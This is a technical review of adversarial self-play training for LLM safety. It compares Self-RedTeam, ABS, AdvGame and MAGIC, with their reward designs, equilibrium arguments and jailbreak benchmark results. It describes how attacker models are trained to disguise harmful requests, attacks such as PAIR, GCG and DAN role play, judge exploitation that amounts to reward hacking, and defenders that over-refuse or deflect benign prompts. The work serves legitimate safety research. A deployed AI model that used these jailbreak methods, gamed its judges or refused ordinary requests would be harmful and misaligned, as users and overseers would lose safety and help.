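Blanket refusal is not an equilibrium under these numbers. An attacker facing a defender that always refuses could send only benign prompts and cut the defender's reward from 2 to 0. The defender would then gain by answering. More generally, Nash equilibrium rules out every mistake the judge can detect. An ideal defender earns the maximum reward of 2 on every prompt. If an equilibrium defender averaged less than 2 on any prompt, the attacker would send that prompt, and the defender would do better by switching to the ideal policy. An equilibrium defender must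 therefore refuse every prompt labelled harmful and give a harmless answer to every prompt labelled benign. This argument assumes that the labels are correct and that the attacker can send any prompt, and it ignores the KL penalty.

Much of the critique applies in a different form. A non-answer to a benign prompt earns as much reward as a good answer, so the real game still has equilibria that earn the same reward, and some of them are useless to users.

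In an appendix, Liu and colleagues address the gap between their theorem and their reward by reinterpreting the extra reward terms as limits on which policies the players may use. The attacker must stay able to write benign prompts, and the defender must not refuse benign queries. They argue that the game is still zero-sum within those limits and that the theorem applies "verbatim". It does not quite, because the proof lets the defender switch to refusing everything, which the new limits forbid. The proof can be repaired by letting the defender switch to the ideal policy instead, as long as some permitted policy is safe on every prompt. Liu and colleagues also concede that training can only approximate hard limits with penalties.

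The measurements do not show blanket refusal either. When La Malfa and colleagues tested the Self-RedTeam models, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 96.8% of XSTest's safe prompts. They also reused Self-RedTeam's judge and its even split of harmful and benign seeds for ABS, so their experiments do not test whether the theoretical equilibrium appears in training.

### Two roles, one set of weights

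The objection to shared weights concerns the training process rather than its endpoint. In Self-RedTeam, each update sums a change that improves the defender and a change that improves the attacker. After a failed attack, the update makes the safe response more likely and the attack prompt less likely. After a successful attack, it makes the attack prompt more likely and the harmful response less likely.

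La Malfa and colleagues argue that these changes conflict. In their account, the model learns to avoid attacks that it already resists instead of finding stronger ones, and both roles end up in a "stagnant middle ground". They call this *self-consistency*. Part of the argument also applies without shared parameters, since an attacker with its own weights would learn to drop failed attacks too. Sharing matters only if what the defender learns changes how the attacker writes, or the reverse.

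Let g_D and g_A be the directions in which the defender's and attacker's rewards push the weights. A small step of size η along g_D changes the attacker's own skill by roughly η (g_A · g_D), ignoring that it now faces a better defender. If the inner product g_A · g_D is zero, the roles do not interfere. If it is positive, each helps the other, and if it is negative, each undoes some of the other's progress.

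Suppose there are only two weights, with g_D = (1, 0) and g_A = (−0.8, 0.6). Both vectors have length 1, and their inner product is −0.8. The combined update is their sum, (0.2, 0.6), which moves the weights 0.2 along g_D and 0.2 along g_A. Each role therefore makes a fifth of the progress it would make with separate weights.

These numbers are invented, and the algebra does not show whether the inner product is negative in a real model. The two roles have different instructions and write different kinds of text, so a model with billions of weights may keep them largely separate. *MAGIC* also asserts that sharing causes conflicting gradients. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* describes the same opposing pulls as a benefit, because they force the model to balance creative attacks with robust defence.

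Self-RedTeam's attackers clearly learned something despite sharing weights. Liu and colleagues measured *perplexity*, or how surprising a text is to a given model. Attacks from a self-play attacker had a perplexity of 20.00 for the starting model, compared with 8.62 for that model's own attacks, so the attacker had moved well away from its starting point. However, unusual text is not necessarily effective, since gibberish would have an even higher perplexity.

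### Attackers that stopped attacking

The most concrete sign of interference comes from Self-RedTeam's appendix. In some runs with Llama 3.1 8B, the attacker began to refuse its task. At around step 200 of one run, it refused to rewrite both a harmful seed about spreading false information and the harmless question about the Khmer Rouge. Another run with the same sequence of seeds completed every rewrite at that point.

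Liu and colleagues then sampled between 3,000 and 5,000 attacks for each model and had a Qwen model count the refusals.

| Model trained by self-play | Attacks that were refusals |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusals removed before training | 7.21% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.10% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.04% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.11% |

They conclude that the problem is specific to Llama, which refuses more readily than Qwen even before self-play, and that its safety training can "leak" into the attacker role through the shared weights. The standard Llama model's 25.27% does not show how much of this leakage happened during self-play. MAGIC reports that the untrained Llama model also often refused to rewrite harmful queries, so the attacker may have been prone to refusal from the start.

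The 7.21% is better evidence of a leak. Liu and colleagues interpret it as a sign that training partly corrects Llama's tendency to refuse, but the two Llama rows have different starting points. The second model had almost no refusals left when training began, giving safe responses to only 1.4% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts. Its attacker's refusals therefore probably came from training the same weights to refuse as a defender. The appendix does not include a count of the attacker's refusals before training, which would settle the question.

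Refusing attackers also give the defender less practice. The attacker rewrites half the seeds, so if a quarter of its rewrites are refusals, about one in eight of the defender's prompts is a refusal. Even so, the standard Llama defender became much safer. It gave harmful responses to 26.2% of WildJailbreak's attacks after the run with attacker refusals and 33.2% after the run without them, a difference well within the usual variation between runs.

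### Two adapters on a frozen model

ABS gives each role its own trainable weights without training two full models. It freezes the original model and trains two *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) adapters, one for each role, so the attacker can affect the defender only through the prompts it writes. An adapter is a pair of small matrices for each layer it modifies, and their product is added to that layer's frozen weights. The *rank* sets the size of the matrices. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a rank-32 adapter has about 250 million parameters, or 1.8% of the model.

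To compare the attackers, La Malfa and colleagues gave each one 100 harmful requests to rewrite and sent the rewritten requests to the same untrained Qwen model. GPT-5.4 counted an attack as successful only if the response gave substantial harmful help. They also ran a tournament in which each method's attacker faced the other method's defender.

| Attacker | Success against the untrained model | Success against the other method's defender |
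|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, 3B | 18% | 6% |
| ABS, 3B | 35% | 17% |
| Self-RedTeam, 7B | 9% | 6% |
| ABS, 7B | 24% | 18% |

The untrained model is the fairer test, because a win in the tournament can come from a strong attacker or a weak opponent. With 100 prompts, gaps of 17 and 15 points are unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't measure how much attackers vary between training runs.

It is less clear that separating the weights caused the gaps. According to GPT-5.4's analysis of the attacks, the 3B Self-RedTeam attacker often wrote comments about making the prompt more detailed instead of an attack. Part of the gap at that size is therefore a difference in basic competence. The same model's score on a commonsense test had fallen from 69.9% to 50.3%, while the ABS model's score stayed at 70%, so training all the weights of a small model may have damaged it more generally. At 7B,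 both attackers wrote coherent prompts, but according to the analysis, ABS disguised its attacks better. The ABS attacks were also much longer, averaging 251 tokens compared with 90.

Besides separating the roles, ABS differs from Self-RedTeam by training small adapters instead of the full model and using a different learning rate for each role. The paper does not include a run with a single adapter shared by both roles that would show which change mattered.

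### Mixed results for the defenders

In La Malfa and colleagues' tests, the advantage of ABS shrank as the models grew. If conflicting gradients were the main problem, ABS should produce better defenders at every size.

| Model and method | Harmful responses to WildJailbreak attacks | Harmful responses to HarmBench attacks | Safe XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, untrained | 94.9% | 24.1% | 96.0% |
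| Qwen2.5 3B, Self-RedTeam | 88.5% | 15.6% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, ABS | 72.1% | 8.8% | 95.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 89.7% | 23.4% | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Self-RedTeam | 72.6% | 15.6% | 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ABS | 75.6% | 15.6% | 88.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, untrained | 84.5% | 11.9% | 98.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, Self-RedTeam | 66.1% | 5.6% | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, ABS | 70.6% | 9.3% | 96.8% |

At 3B, ABS did better than Self-RedTeam on all seven of the paper's measures of safety on harmful prompts. At 7B, each method did better on three measures and they tied on one. At 14B, Self-RedTeam did better on five of the seven, and ABS gave harmful responses to 2.2% of plain harmful prompts, compared with 1.7% for the untrained model. Larger models may have enough capacity to keep the two roles apart in the same weights, although the experiments do not test this.

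Self-RedTeam also does much worse in these tests than in Liu and colleagues' own. Liu and colleagues found that it halved the 14B model's rate of harmful responses to WildJailbreak's attacks, from 74.2% to 37.2%, whereas La Malfa and colleagues measured a fall of about a fifth. Neither paper explains the difference. Liu and colleagues trained their defenders with a specific hidden-reasoning format, so the defenders could do worse when a test presents its prompts differently. If that happened here, the comparison overstates ABS's advantage.

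La Malfa and colleagues also claim that separate adapters preserve compliance with benign prompts better than shared weights do. They cite an XSTest score of 91.5% for the 7B model, but their main results list 88.4%, slightly below Self-RedTeam's 88.8%.

### Adapters that collapsed

Some ABS runs broke down completely, typically leaving a defender that answered with a string of exclamation marks. One 7B run with a rank-32 adapter looked normal at step 50, answering 90.4% of XSTest's safe prompts, but by step 100 it answered only 3.2%. A rank-16 adapter on the same model still worked at step 100, and the paper uses it for the 7B results.

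The broken model also had a 100% attack success rate on WildJailbreak and DAN, a set of prompts that ask a model to play an unrestricted character. La Malfa and colleagues attribute the scores to random guessing. A judge that labels meaningless text as harmful would also produce these scores. Someone who saw only the two scores might conclude that the model had become completely compliant.

This collapse is probably not a degenerate equilibrium. If the training judge labelled the broken output as harmful too, the defender was losing reward on nearly every prompt, and almost any change in its behaviour would have increased its reward. La Malfa and colleagues attribute the collapse to unstable adapter training and say that larger models need careful tuning to avoid it.

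*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) also gives each role its own adapter, but alternates between them every ten steps. Half of each defender batch is benign, and the defender's rewards for safety and helpfulness have equal weight. The defender is saved when the attacker's reward stops rising. The paper reports that neither player improves after that point, and that more training only risks overfitting the defender to the attacker's narrow set of strategies.

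## AdvGame: separate goals for the players and a judge that compares

Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play gives each role its own weights but keeps the game zero-sum. AdvGame, which Paulus and colleagues developed at Meta, also trains two separate models, but it changes the attacker's reward so that the attacker no longer gains from a response that is merely bad.

One reason for using separate models is the worry about entangled objectives. Paulus and colleagues add that a model able to write harmful attacks "will necessarily be unsafe" as a defender. That seems too strong, because a model can write a disguised request without answering it, and Self-RedTeam's defenders became safer while sharing weights with the attacker.

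### How gibberish wins a zero-sum game

AdvGame's judge compares the defender's response with the seed prompt. On a benign seed, a good response is a helpful answer. On a harmful seed, it is a *deflection*, which gives the user safe, related information in place of what they asked for. In a zero-sum version of this game, the attacker would win whenever the response fell short of the standard for that seed, so it could win on any seed by confusing the defender into writing nonsense.

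Confusing a model may also be easier than persuading it to give a harmful answer. Suppose disguised requests get a harmful answer 10% of the time, and contradictory instructions get nonsense 40% of the time. Under a zero-sum reward, the contradictory instructions earn the attacker four times as much on average. The defender then spends its training learning to stay coherent and gets little practice at recognising disguised requests. Paulus and colleagues expect such a game to end far from its equilibrium, with a defender that is not robust.

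The attacker's KL penalty offers limited protection here, because a prompt that confuses the defender can itself be readable English.

### Swapping the standards

AdvGame judges the attacker and the defender by different standards. The attacker earns reward when the defender complies with a harmful seed or deflects a benign one, while the defender aims to do the reverse. The attacker therefore has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. In the table, a response scores 1 if it meets a given standard and 0 otherwise. The defender's reward is the same under both schemes.

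| Seed | Defender's response | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward, zero-sum | Attacker's reward, AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Harmful | Deflection | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Benign | Answer | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Benign | Deflection | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Benign | Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The attacker gets 0 for gibberish in both columns. This is the highest reward it can get in the zero-sum game but the lowest in AdvGame, where a failed attack also gets 0.

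When a response is a clear answer or a clear deflection, the AdvGame reward is the zero-sum reward plus 1. Adding a constant does not change which prompts an attacker prefers, so AdvGame would be equivalent to a zero-sum game if every response were one or the other. The two schemes differ only on responses that are neither.

The argument is sound, but the experiments do not test it. None of the ablations (runs that change one part of the method) uses a zero-sum reward, so nobody knows how often a zero-sum attacker would have found this trick, or how much of AdvGame's success comes from blocking it. The comparison with Self-RedTeam does not answer these questions either, because Self-RedTeam differs from AdvGame in many ways besides giving the defender full reward for a garbled reply to a benign prompt.

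### What counts as a deflection

The deflection judge scores responses from 0 to 10. Direct answers, unreadable text and replies that ignore the query get 0 to 2. Plain refusals get 3 to 5. Replies that redirect the user constructively, offer related information or ask a clarifying question get 8 to 10.

The judge must apply this scale even to harmless queries. One worked example in its instructions gives a complete chocolate cake recipe a score of 0 because the recipe answers the question. This score makes sense because the same standard rewards the attacker on benign seeds, where the attacker tries to find harmless questions that the defender will not answer properly.

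Blanket refusal is a poor strategy under these scores. Suppose a refusal earns 4 on a harmful seed and 0 on a benign one, while the right kind of response earns 9 on either. With equal numbers of each, refusing everything averages 2, deflecting everything averages 4.5 and the intended behaviour averages 9. The main risk is now blanket deflection, where the defender gives every request a courteous non-answer. Unlike Self-RedTeam's labels, AdvGame's compliance judge should mark down such a reply to a benign prompt, because it is instructed to prefer the more compliant and useful response.

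The scores also change what a defender should do when it is unsure. If p is the chance that a prompt came from a harmful seed, answering earns 9(1 − p) and deflecting earns 9p, so answering is better whenever p is below one half. In Self-RedTeam, with equal rewards, the threshold is one third. Refusing earns only 4p, so it is never the best choice.

In one exchange in the appendix, the attacker poses as a researcher who needs anonymised patient records, and the trained defender deflects. It explains that it cannot supply them, then describes how to approach the health authority and get approval from an ethics committee. This is much more useful than a refusal. It is also close to what a good assistant would tell a real researcher, which is an advantage when the defender cannot tell who is asking.

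### The faithfulness gate

The compliance and deflection judges see the seed and the responses but not the attacker's rewritten prompt. Paulus and colleagues withhold the prompt so that the attacker cannot manipulate the verdict by planting text in it.

This creates a loophole. Suppose the seed asks how to prune roses, the attacker's rewrite asks how to repair a bicycle, and the defender gives good advice on bicycles. The judge is given only the question about roses, so it classifies the answer as a deflection, and the attacker wins although the defender did nothing wrong.

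To close the loophole, a separate check classifies each rewrite as faithful to its seed or not. A faithful rewrite always beats an unfaithful one, regardless of the responses they drew. In Self-RedTeam, by contrast, faithfulness is one of several rewards added together, so a large enough gain in the others can outweigh it. The check also keeps unfaithful prompts out of the defender's training.

The attacker's instructions define faithfulness differently for harmful and benign seeds. For a harmful seed, an answer to the rewrite must also answer the seed, which rules out milder versions of the request. For a benign seed, an answer to the seed must also answer the rewrite, which stops the attacker from adding a harmful demand to an innocent question. Both kinds of semantic drift earn an attacker easy reward.

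However, the gate works by comparing two rewrites, so it needs at least one of them to be faithful. AdvGame's attacker writes two rewrites of each seed, and the training code skips the seed if both are unfaithful. If 60% of rewrites are faithful, 48% of seeds produce a mixed pair that pushes the attacker back towards faithfulness. If only 5% are faithful, fewer than 10% of seeds produce a mixed pair, and about 90% are skipped. An attacker that wrote only unfaithful rewrites would get no correction from the gate. This is unlikely at the start of training, when the attacker still mostly follows its instructions.

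The gate can also change the defender's mix of prompts. If the seeds are evenly split and 90% of harmful rewrites pass but only 60% of benign ones do, 60% of the prompts that reach the defender are harmful. The defender then earns more by deflecting everything than by answering everything. A designer could monitor the pass rates and add benign seeds to correct the mix.

### Learning from comparisons

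The defender writes two responses to each rewrite that passes the gate, and the judge picks the better one. If both rewrites of a seed pass, the judge then compares the two chosen responses, this time by the attacker's standard.

Using the better of the two responses makes the attacker's task harder. If an attack draws a harmful answer half the time, both responses are harmful only a quarter of the time. If it works 20% of the time, both are harmful only 4% of the time, so the attacker has more reason to look for reliable attacks. Paulus and colleagues call this the "optimistic" version, and in their appendix it produced a slightly better defender than the ordinary version.

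Both models then learn from the winning and losing texts through *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which needs no numerical reward. With w for the winner, l for the loser, π for the model in training and π₀ for its reference model, training minimises

−log σ( β log[ π(w) π₀(l) / (π₀(w) π(l)) ] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as the model makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely, relative to the reference model. It comes from the same formula for the best policy under a KL penalty that governs attackers trained alone, with the judge's choices standing in for the reward.

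AdvGame sets the KL weight β to 0.1, ten times the value in Self-RedTeam, but the two numbers are not comparable. At the optimum, β times the logarithm in the formula equals the log-odds that the judge prefers w to l. If the judge prefers one type of response 90% of the time (odds of 9 to 1), the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. A gibberish prompt would overcome a 40-nat handicap if the judge preferred its results in more than 98.2% of comparisons. In a zero-sum game, the judge should almost always rank a good deflection above nonsense, so a weight of 0.1 might not be enough to prevent gibberish prompts.

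AdvGame trains for at most 1,000 updates, so it stops long before such extremes. But a preference signal shows only which text won, not by how much, so a small advantage that the judge always detects counts as much as a large one. Paulus and colleagues acknowledge that the implied reward in DPO has no upper limit and can overwhelm the KL penalty. They also tried IPO, a variant whose squared-error loss gives each comparison a finite target, and it performed similarly to DPO.

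### Averaged models

After each update, AdvGame blends the new weights into a running average. The averaged attacker and defender, rather than the latest versions, write the next batch of training prompts and responses. These averaged models are also the final output of training.

The idea comes from a method for finding Nash equilibria in which each player trains against a mixture of its current policy and the reference model. Sampling from the exact mixture would require a sum over every possible response, so the average is a cheap substitute. The paper gives a decay rate of 0.95, which normally means that each step keeps 95% of the old average. A change in the weights would then take about 14 updates to come halfway into effect. (The printed formula assigns the 95% to the new weights, which would leave almost no averaging.)

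Averaging keeps each player from having to adapt to an opponent that changes abruptly. DPO is compatible with averaging because its loss can use texts that another model wrote. GRPO is designed to learn from the current model's own samples, and its safety results in the paper's appendix were better without averaging.

### An equilibrium for a defender that knows the seed

Paulus and colleagues argue that their game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. With a KL penalty, the defender has a single best policy for each prompt, whatever the attacker does, and the attacker has a single best policy against that defender. If this held in training, it would remove the problem that La Malfa and colleagues found in the simplified zero-sum game, where useful and useless defenders could both be at equilibrium.

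The proof treats the defender's best policy as depending on the seed and its category as well as on the prompt. The real defender sees only the prompt and, as the paper notes, has to infer the rest. This matters when the same prompt could come from a harmful or a benign seed. For example, a question about dangerous doses of a medicine might be a rewrite of a poisoner's request or of a worried parent's. The best response then depends on how often the attacker produces the question from each seed. The defender still has one best response to any given attacker, but because that response can change with the attacker, the proof does not show that the game has only one equilibrium.

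### Which parts mattered

The ablations used Qwen2.5 7B. The table shows how often HarmBench's ready-made jailbreaks drew a harmful response when Paulus and colleagues changed the method.

| Version of AdvGame | Attack success rate on HarmBench |
|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% |
| Attacker not trained to attack better | 5.1% |
| Judge scores each response singly | 14.1% |
| GRPO in place of preference learning | 14.9% |
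| No averaging | 19.9% |
| Untrained model, for comparison | 31.6% |

Averaging made the largest difference. Without it, the defender did worse on this test than the Self-RedTeam model, whose rate was 16.8%. A learning attacker made almost no difference here, unlike on WildJailbreak.

A judge that scores texts one at a time has to apply the same scale consistently across thousands of them. If one response is better than another by 1 point, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the worse response gets the higher score 32% of the time. When the judge sees both responses at once, any error that affects them equally cancels out. AdvGame's pairwise judge still gives each response a score from 0 to 10, but it sees both responses when scoring, and the scores only have to be right relative to each other.

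Paulus and colleagues attribute the weaker results of single scoring to reward hacking, partly because that run looked better during training when measured by its own judge's rewards. Random scoring errors could also explain some of the gap. They do not claim that pairwise judging is always better.

On this test, the judging method rather than the algorithm may explain most of the difference between GRPO and the full method. GRPO's main results use single scores, because pairwise judging made GRPO safer but noticeably less useful. Its 14.9% is almost the same as the 14.1% for preference learning with single scores.

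In the appendix, Paulus and colleagues also replaced the 32-billion-parameter judge with a 7-billion-parameter one. Rewards rose, and they suspect that the models were exploiting the weaker judge. The smaller judge might simply score more generously, so higher rewards alone are neither proof of exploitation nor a sign of progress. In another experiment, removing the attacker's hidden reasoning before it writes a prompt slightly improved both safety and usefulness.

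### The cost for Llama

The full method made both starting models much safer, but the side effects differed. The table compares it with Self-RedTeam, represented by the published Qwen model and a Llama model that Paulus and colleagues trained with the published code. Lower is better in the first three result columns, and higher is better in the rest.

| Model and method | HarmBench attacks | WildJailbreak attacks | DAN role-play prompts | Benign WildJailbreak prompts answered | Safe XSTest prompts answered | AlpacaEval score |
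|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | 100.0% | 82.4% | 29.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% | 98.4% | 82.8% | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 94.4% | 81.2% | 27.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 25.0% | 58.6% | 49.3% | 98.8% | 84.4% | 29.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Self-RedTeam | 14.9% | 11.5% | 32.3% | 72.8% | 75.6% | 13.1 |
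| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvGame | 7.4% | 6.4% | 42.0% | 69.9% | 88.0% | 32.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvGame with GRPO | 1.7% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 45.6% | 80.8% | 18.3 |

Qwen lost little, but Llama's compliance with benign WildJailbreak prompts fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, while its compliance on XSTest rose from 84.4% to 88.0%. Self-RedTeam's Llama defender showed the same difference between plain questions and benign prompts that look like jailbreaks.

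Llama is a likely cause, since two methods with quite different rewards left it answering about 70% of these prompts. Before training, it refuses more readily than Qwen, and when a prompt is equally likely to be harmful or benign, AdvGame gives the same reward for answering and deflecting, so the starting model's habits can determine which it does. However, the Llama run also used a different attacker and a different judge, both Llama models with their refusal behaviour removed, and these could also have affected the result.

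The safety columns can be misleading on their own. The GRPO version has the lowest attack success rates in the table, but it also refuses more than half of the benign WildJailbreak prompts. On Qwen, the GRPO version answered 93.6% of those prompts but was less safe than the full method, so the same change in training pushed one model towards refusal and left the other too compliant.

The compliance columns may count polite deflections of benign prompts as answers, and this defender learned to deflect. The AlpacaEval scores suggest that everyday answers did not get worse, and Llama's score on Arena-Hard, a set of more demanding user requests, rose from 33.6 to 41.0. But neither test contains many harmless prompts that sound dangerous, where needless deflection is most likely.

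Llama's result on DAN was also disappointing. In an appendix comparing the AdvGame defender with latent adversarial training and other defences, attacks using these prompts succeeded 42.0% of the time against AdvGame and no more than 1% of the time against any of the others. However, the other defences made the model less useful, with AlpacaEval scores between 9.4 and 28.2.

### Readable attacks only

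AdvGame keeps its attacker close to a language model that writes ordinary text, so the defender trains only against readable prompts. Paulus and colleagues chose this because the space of all possible strings is too large to explore, and because they think developers should catch unreadable attacks with a separate filter that flags improbable text.

AdvGame tests the finished Qwen defenders against attacks aimed at each model individually. PAIR and TAP use a language model to repeatedly revise a readable prompt based on the target's replies. GCG, the token search that R2D2 trains against, usually produces strings that look like nonsense.

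| Qwen2.5 7B model | PAIR | TAP | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% |
| AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% |

AdvGame is far ahead on readable attacks but slightly behind Self-RedTeam on GCG. It still improves substantially on the untrained model against GCG, so some of the training carries over to text unlike anything its attacker wrote.

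The trained attacker is also useful on its own. Given ten attempts at each request and no feedback from the target, it broke the untrained Qwen model on 55.6% of requests, more than PAIR or TAP, and the AdvGame defender on 11.3%. Each AdvGame run had a budget of up to 48 hours on 16 high-end GPUs, far more compute than a typical Self-RedTeam experiment needs.

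## MAGIC: an attacker that must keep finding something to learn from

AdvGame's judge picks the better of two outputs, so the attacker can usually learn from the winner even when both attacks are bad. MAGIC also trains two separate models, but it uses GRPO and rewards based on a classifier's labels. Under GRPO, every attack in a group can fail in the same way, leaving the attacker nothing to learn from. MAGIC therefore trains the attacker to write attacks before the game begins.

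### Two models taking turns

The attacker rewrites a harmful or benign seed, the defender answers, and the classifier Qwen3Guard checks the prompt and the response. The reward has three parts, weighted 1.0 for harm, 0.5 for refusal and 0.5 for format. If these combine as they do in Self-RedTeam, whose attacker instructions MAGIC reuses, the defender should answer only when a prompt has less than a one-in-four chance of being harmful.

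The defender trains first while the attacker is frozen, and the two alternate every 15 steps. Freezing the opponent keeps the reward for a given output stable during each turn. But because the defender goes first, the attacker starts training against a defender that has already adapted to it.

MAGIC sets the weight of the KL penalty to zero. A small learning rate and an early stop, at step 200 of a planned 300, limit how much training can change the models. None of the listed rewards is for keeping the seed's meaning, though the attacker is instructed to stay on topic. The code published for *MAGIC* includes a score for the rewrites and another for the quality of the defender's answers, but both are marked "Not yet integrated for testing".

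### Why the attacker needs lessons

Like Self-RedTeam's Llama attacker, a safety-trained model may refuse to write attacks. If it refuses 95% of the time and 20% of its attacks succeed, only 1% of its outputs are successful attacks.

MAGIC dealt with this by supervised training of the attacker on SorryBench, a dataset of 440 unsafe instructions rewritten in different ways. It used 11 kinds of rewrite, including role play, technical jargon and appeals to authority. A language model also wrote a first-person train of thought leading from each plain request to its disguised version, so that the attacker learned to plan rewrites as well as copy them.

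Removing a model's refusals does not have the same effect as attacker training, because a model can be willing to write an attack and still be bad at it. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, a Llama model with its refusal behaviour removed broke GPT-4.1 on 14.1% of requests from AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model broke it on 15.8% of requests before attacker training and 72.5% after.

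### When every attack fails

GRPO draws G outputs for the same input and turns each output's reward r into an *advantage*, which sets how strongly training reinforces or discourages that output:

advantage = (r − μ) / σ

Here μ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation. Suppose an attack earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and k of the G attacks succeed. Then μ is k/G and σ is √(k(G − k))/G, which gives

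advantage of a success = √((G − k)/k)

advantage of a failure = −√(k/(G − k))

If one of eight attacks succeeds, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero.

A single success is enough for a useful update, but getting that one success is difficult. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the size of the update is proportional to σ. For a group of eight, σ is 0.33 with one success and 0.5 with four, so a single success produces an update about two thirds as large as an even split.

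If each attack succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of a mixed group, with at least one success and one failure, is

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

MAGIC draws four outputs per input, while *Learning to Attack and Defend* draws eight for single-message attacks.

| Success rate per attack | Mixed groups, 4 attacks | Mixed groups, 8 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 99.2% |
| 30% | 75% | 94% |
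| 10% | 34% | 57% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

At a success rate of 0.1%, more than 99% of the attacker's groups provide no learning signal. Most groups provide none once the success rate falls below about 16% with four attacks per group, or about 8% with eight.

An average success rate can also hide the problem. If an attacker always succeeds on 30% of seeds and never succeeds on the others, its average success rate is 30%. The table gives 94% mixed groups for that rate, but this attacker produces none. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, prove that when success rates vary between inputs, the true share of wasted groups is always at least as high as the average suggests. When they trained a model on school mathematics with two attempts per problem, the average implied that 56% of groups would be wasted, but 90% were. The model never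 solved 57.5% of the problems and always solved 22.5%.

Wasted groups are common in ordinary training too. *EP-GRPO* (2026) found that 58.77% of the steps in one mathematics run with groups of eight had no variation in reward, and that this share rose as training went on.

MAGIC's results suggest that its attacker quickly runs short of signal to learn from. MAGIC gave the trained attacker one attempt at each of 600 plain harmful requests, with GPT-4o as judge. The attacker succeeded 58.0% of the time against an untrained Qwen model and 9.0% of the time against the MAGIC defender. If every request were equally hard, groups of four attempts would contain both successes and failures 86% of the time at the first rate and 31% at the second. The real shares are probably lower, because some requests are much harder than others.

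### Blanket refusal can persist for the same reason

The formula also applies to the defender. Suppose a defender refuses a benign prompt 99% of the time and the reward penalises every refusal. With four responses per prompt, 96% of groups contain only refusals. In those groups, all four responses earn the same low reward, so their advantages are zero and training does nothing to correct them. At a refusal rate of 99.9%, only one group in 250 gives the defender anything to learn from.

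A defender can therefore get stuck refusing every prompt even when that is a bad policy under the reward and not part of any equilibrium. Self-RedTeam is less likely to get stuck this way because its update rule compares each output with the whole batch. A refused benign prompt earns less than the batch average, so training discourages the refusal even if the defender refuses that prompt every time.

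A KL penalty could also help, since it still acts when the advantages are zero. It would pull the defender back toward a reference model that answers most benign prompts. It could harm an attacker, though, by pulling it back toward a reference model that refuses to attack. MAGIC has no KL penalty, so a uniform group has no effect on either model.

### Learning from uniform groups

One remedy is to stop comparing outputs only with their own group. Nie and colleagues gave every success an advantage of +1 and every failure −1. With groups of four, this raised accuracy on the mathematics test from 28.4% to 73.8%. With groups of eight, the difference was much smaller, with 81.7% for the group comparison and 85.8% for the fixed scores.

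He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, add invented reward values to a group whose answers all got the same reward, before computing the group's average. If every answer is wrong, the invented values raise the average, so every real answer gets a negative advantage. This cut the share of wasted groups from 28–45% to 11–18% and improved accuracy by 4 to 6 points, though He and colleagues acknowledge that it biases the updates.

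These methods may suit a struggling attacker less well than a model training on mathematics, which already solves some problems. When all attacks fail, both methods push the attacker away from everything it tried without showing it what would work. As the success rate falls, the average push toward success shrinks, but the random push away from whatever the model wrote stays at full strength. An attacker with almost no successes could be pushed away from fluent, on-topic prompts as easily as from bad ones, and without a KL penalty nothing would pull it back.

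### Graded rewards

A judge can also give partial credit, so that eight failed attacks still earn different rewards. *Learning to Attack and Defend*, from a team at Microsoft, has GPT-4.1 score each response from 0 to 10 for how well it matches the intent of the harmful request (a), how harmful it is (c) and how detailed it is (d). The attack reward is

a × (c + d) / 200

A flat refusal scores about 0, while a response that starts to engage with the request scores slightly more. A second reward scores the attacker's prompt similarly. It multiplies the score for faithfulness to the request by the sum of the scores for coherence and for following the assigned strategy, so an attacker whose prompt strays from the request gets almost nothing from this reward.

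Attackers that reason before writing get a third reward for their reasoning, which falls to zero if they decide against doing the task. During training, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model's success rate on AdvBench rose from 0.0% to 79.1%. Its reasoning reward was near zero at first and rose after about ten steps. A reward based only on success would have given this model almost nothing to learn from at the start, but the paper has no run without the extra rewards to confirm that they caused the improvement.

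*Learning to Inject* (2026) gets a graded signal in another way, by also comparing each attack with the best one found so far.

Partial credit can make training reinforce noise in the judge's scores. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so an attack that scores 0.02 among seven zeros gets the same advantage, 2.65, as it would with a score of 1, even if the 0.02 is only noise.

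The attack formula also gives up to 0.5 to a completely harmless response if the judge rates it as detailed and on target. The defender earns 1 minus the attack reward on harmful requests, so it could lose half its reward for a thorough, safe answer but none for a curt refusal. How often this happens depends on whether the judge rates a safe alternative as matching the intent of a harmful request.

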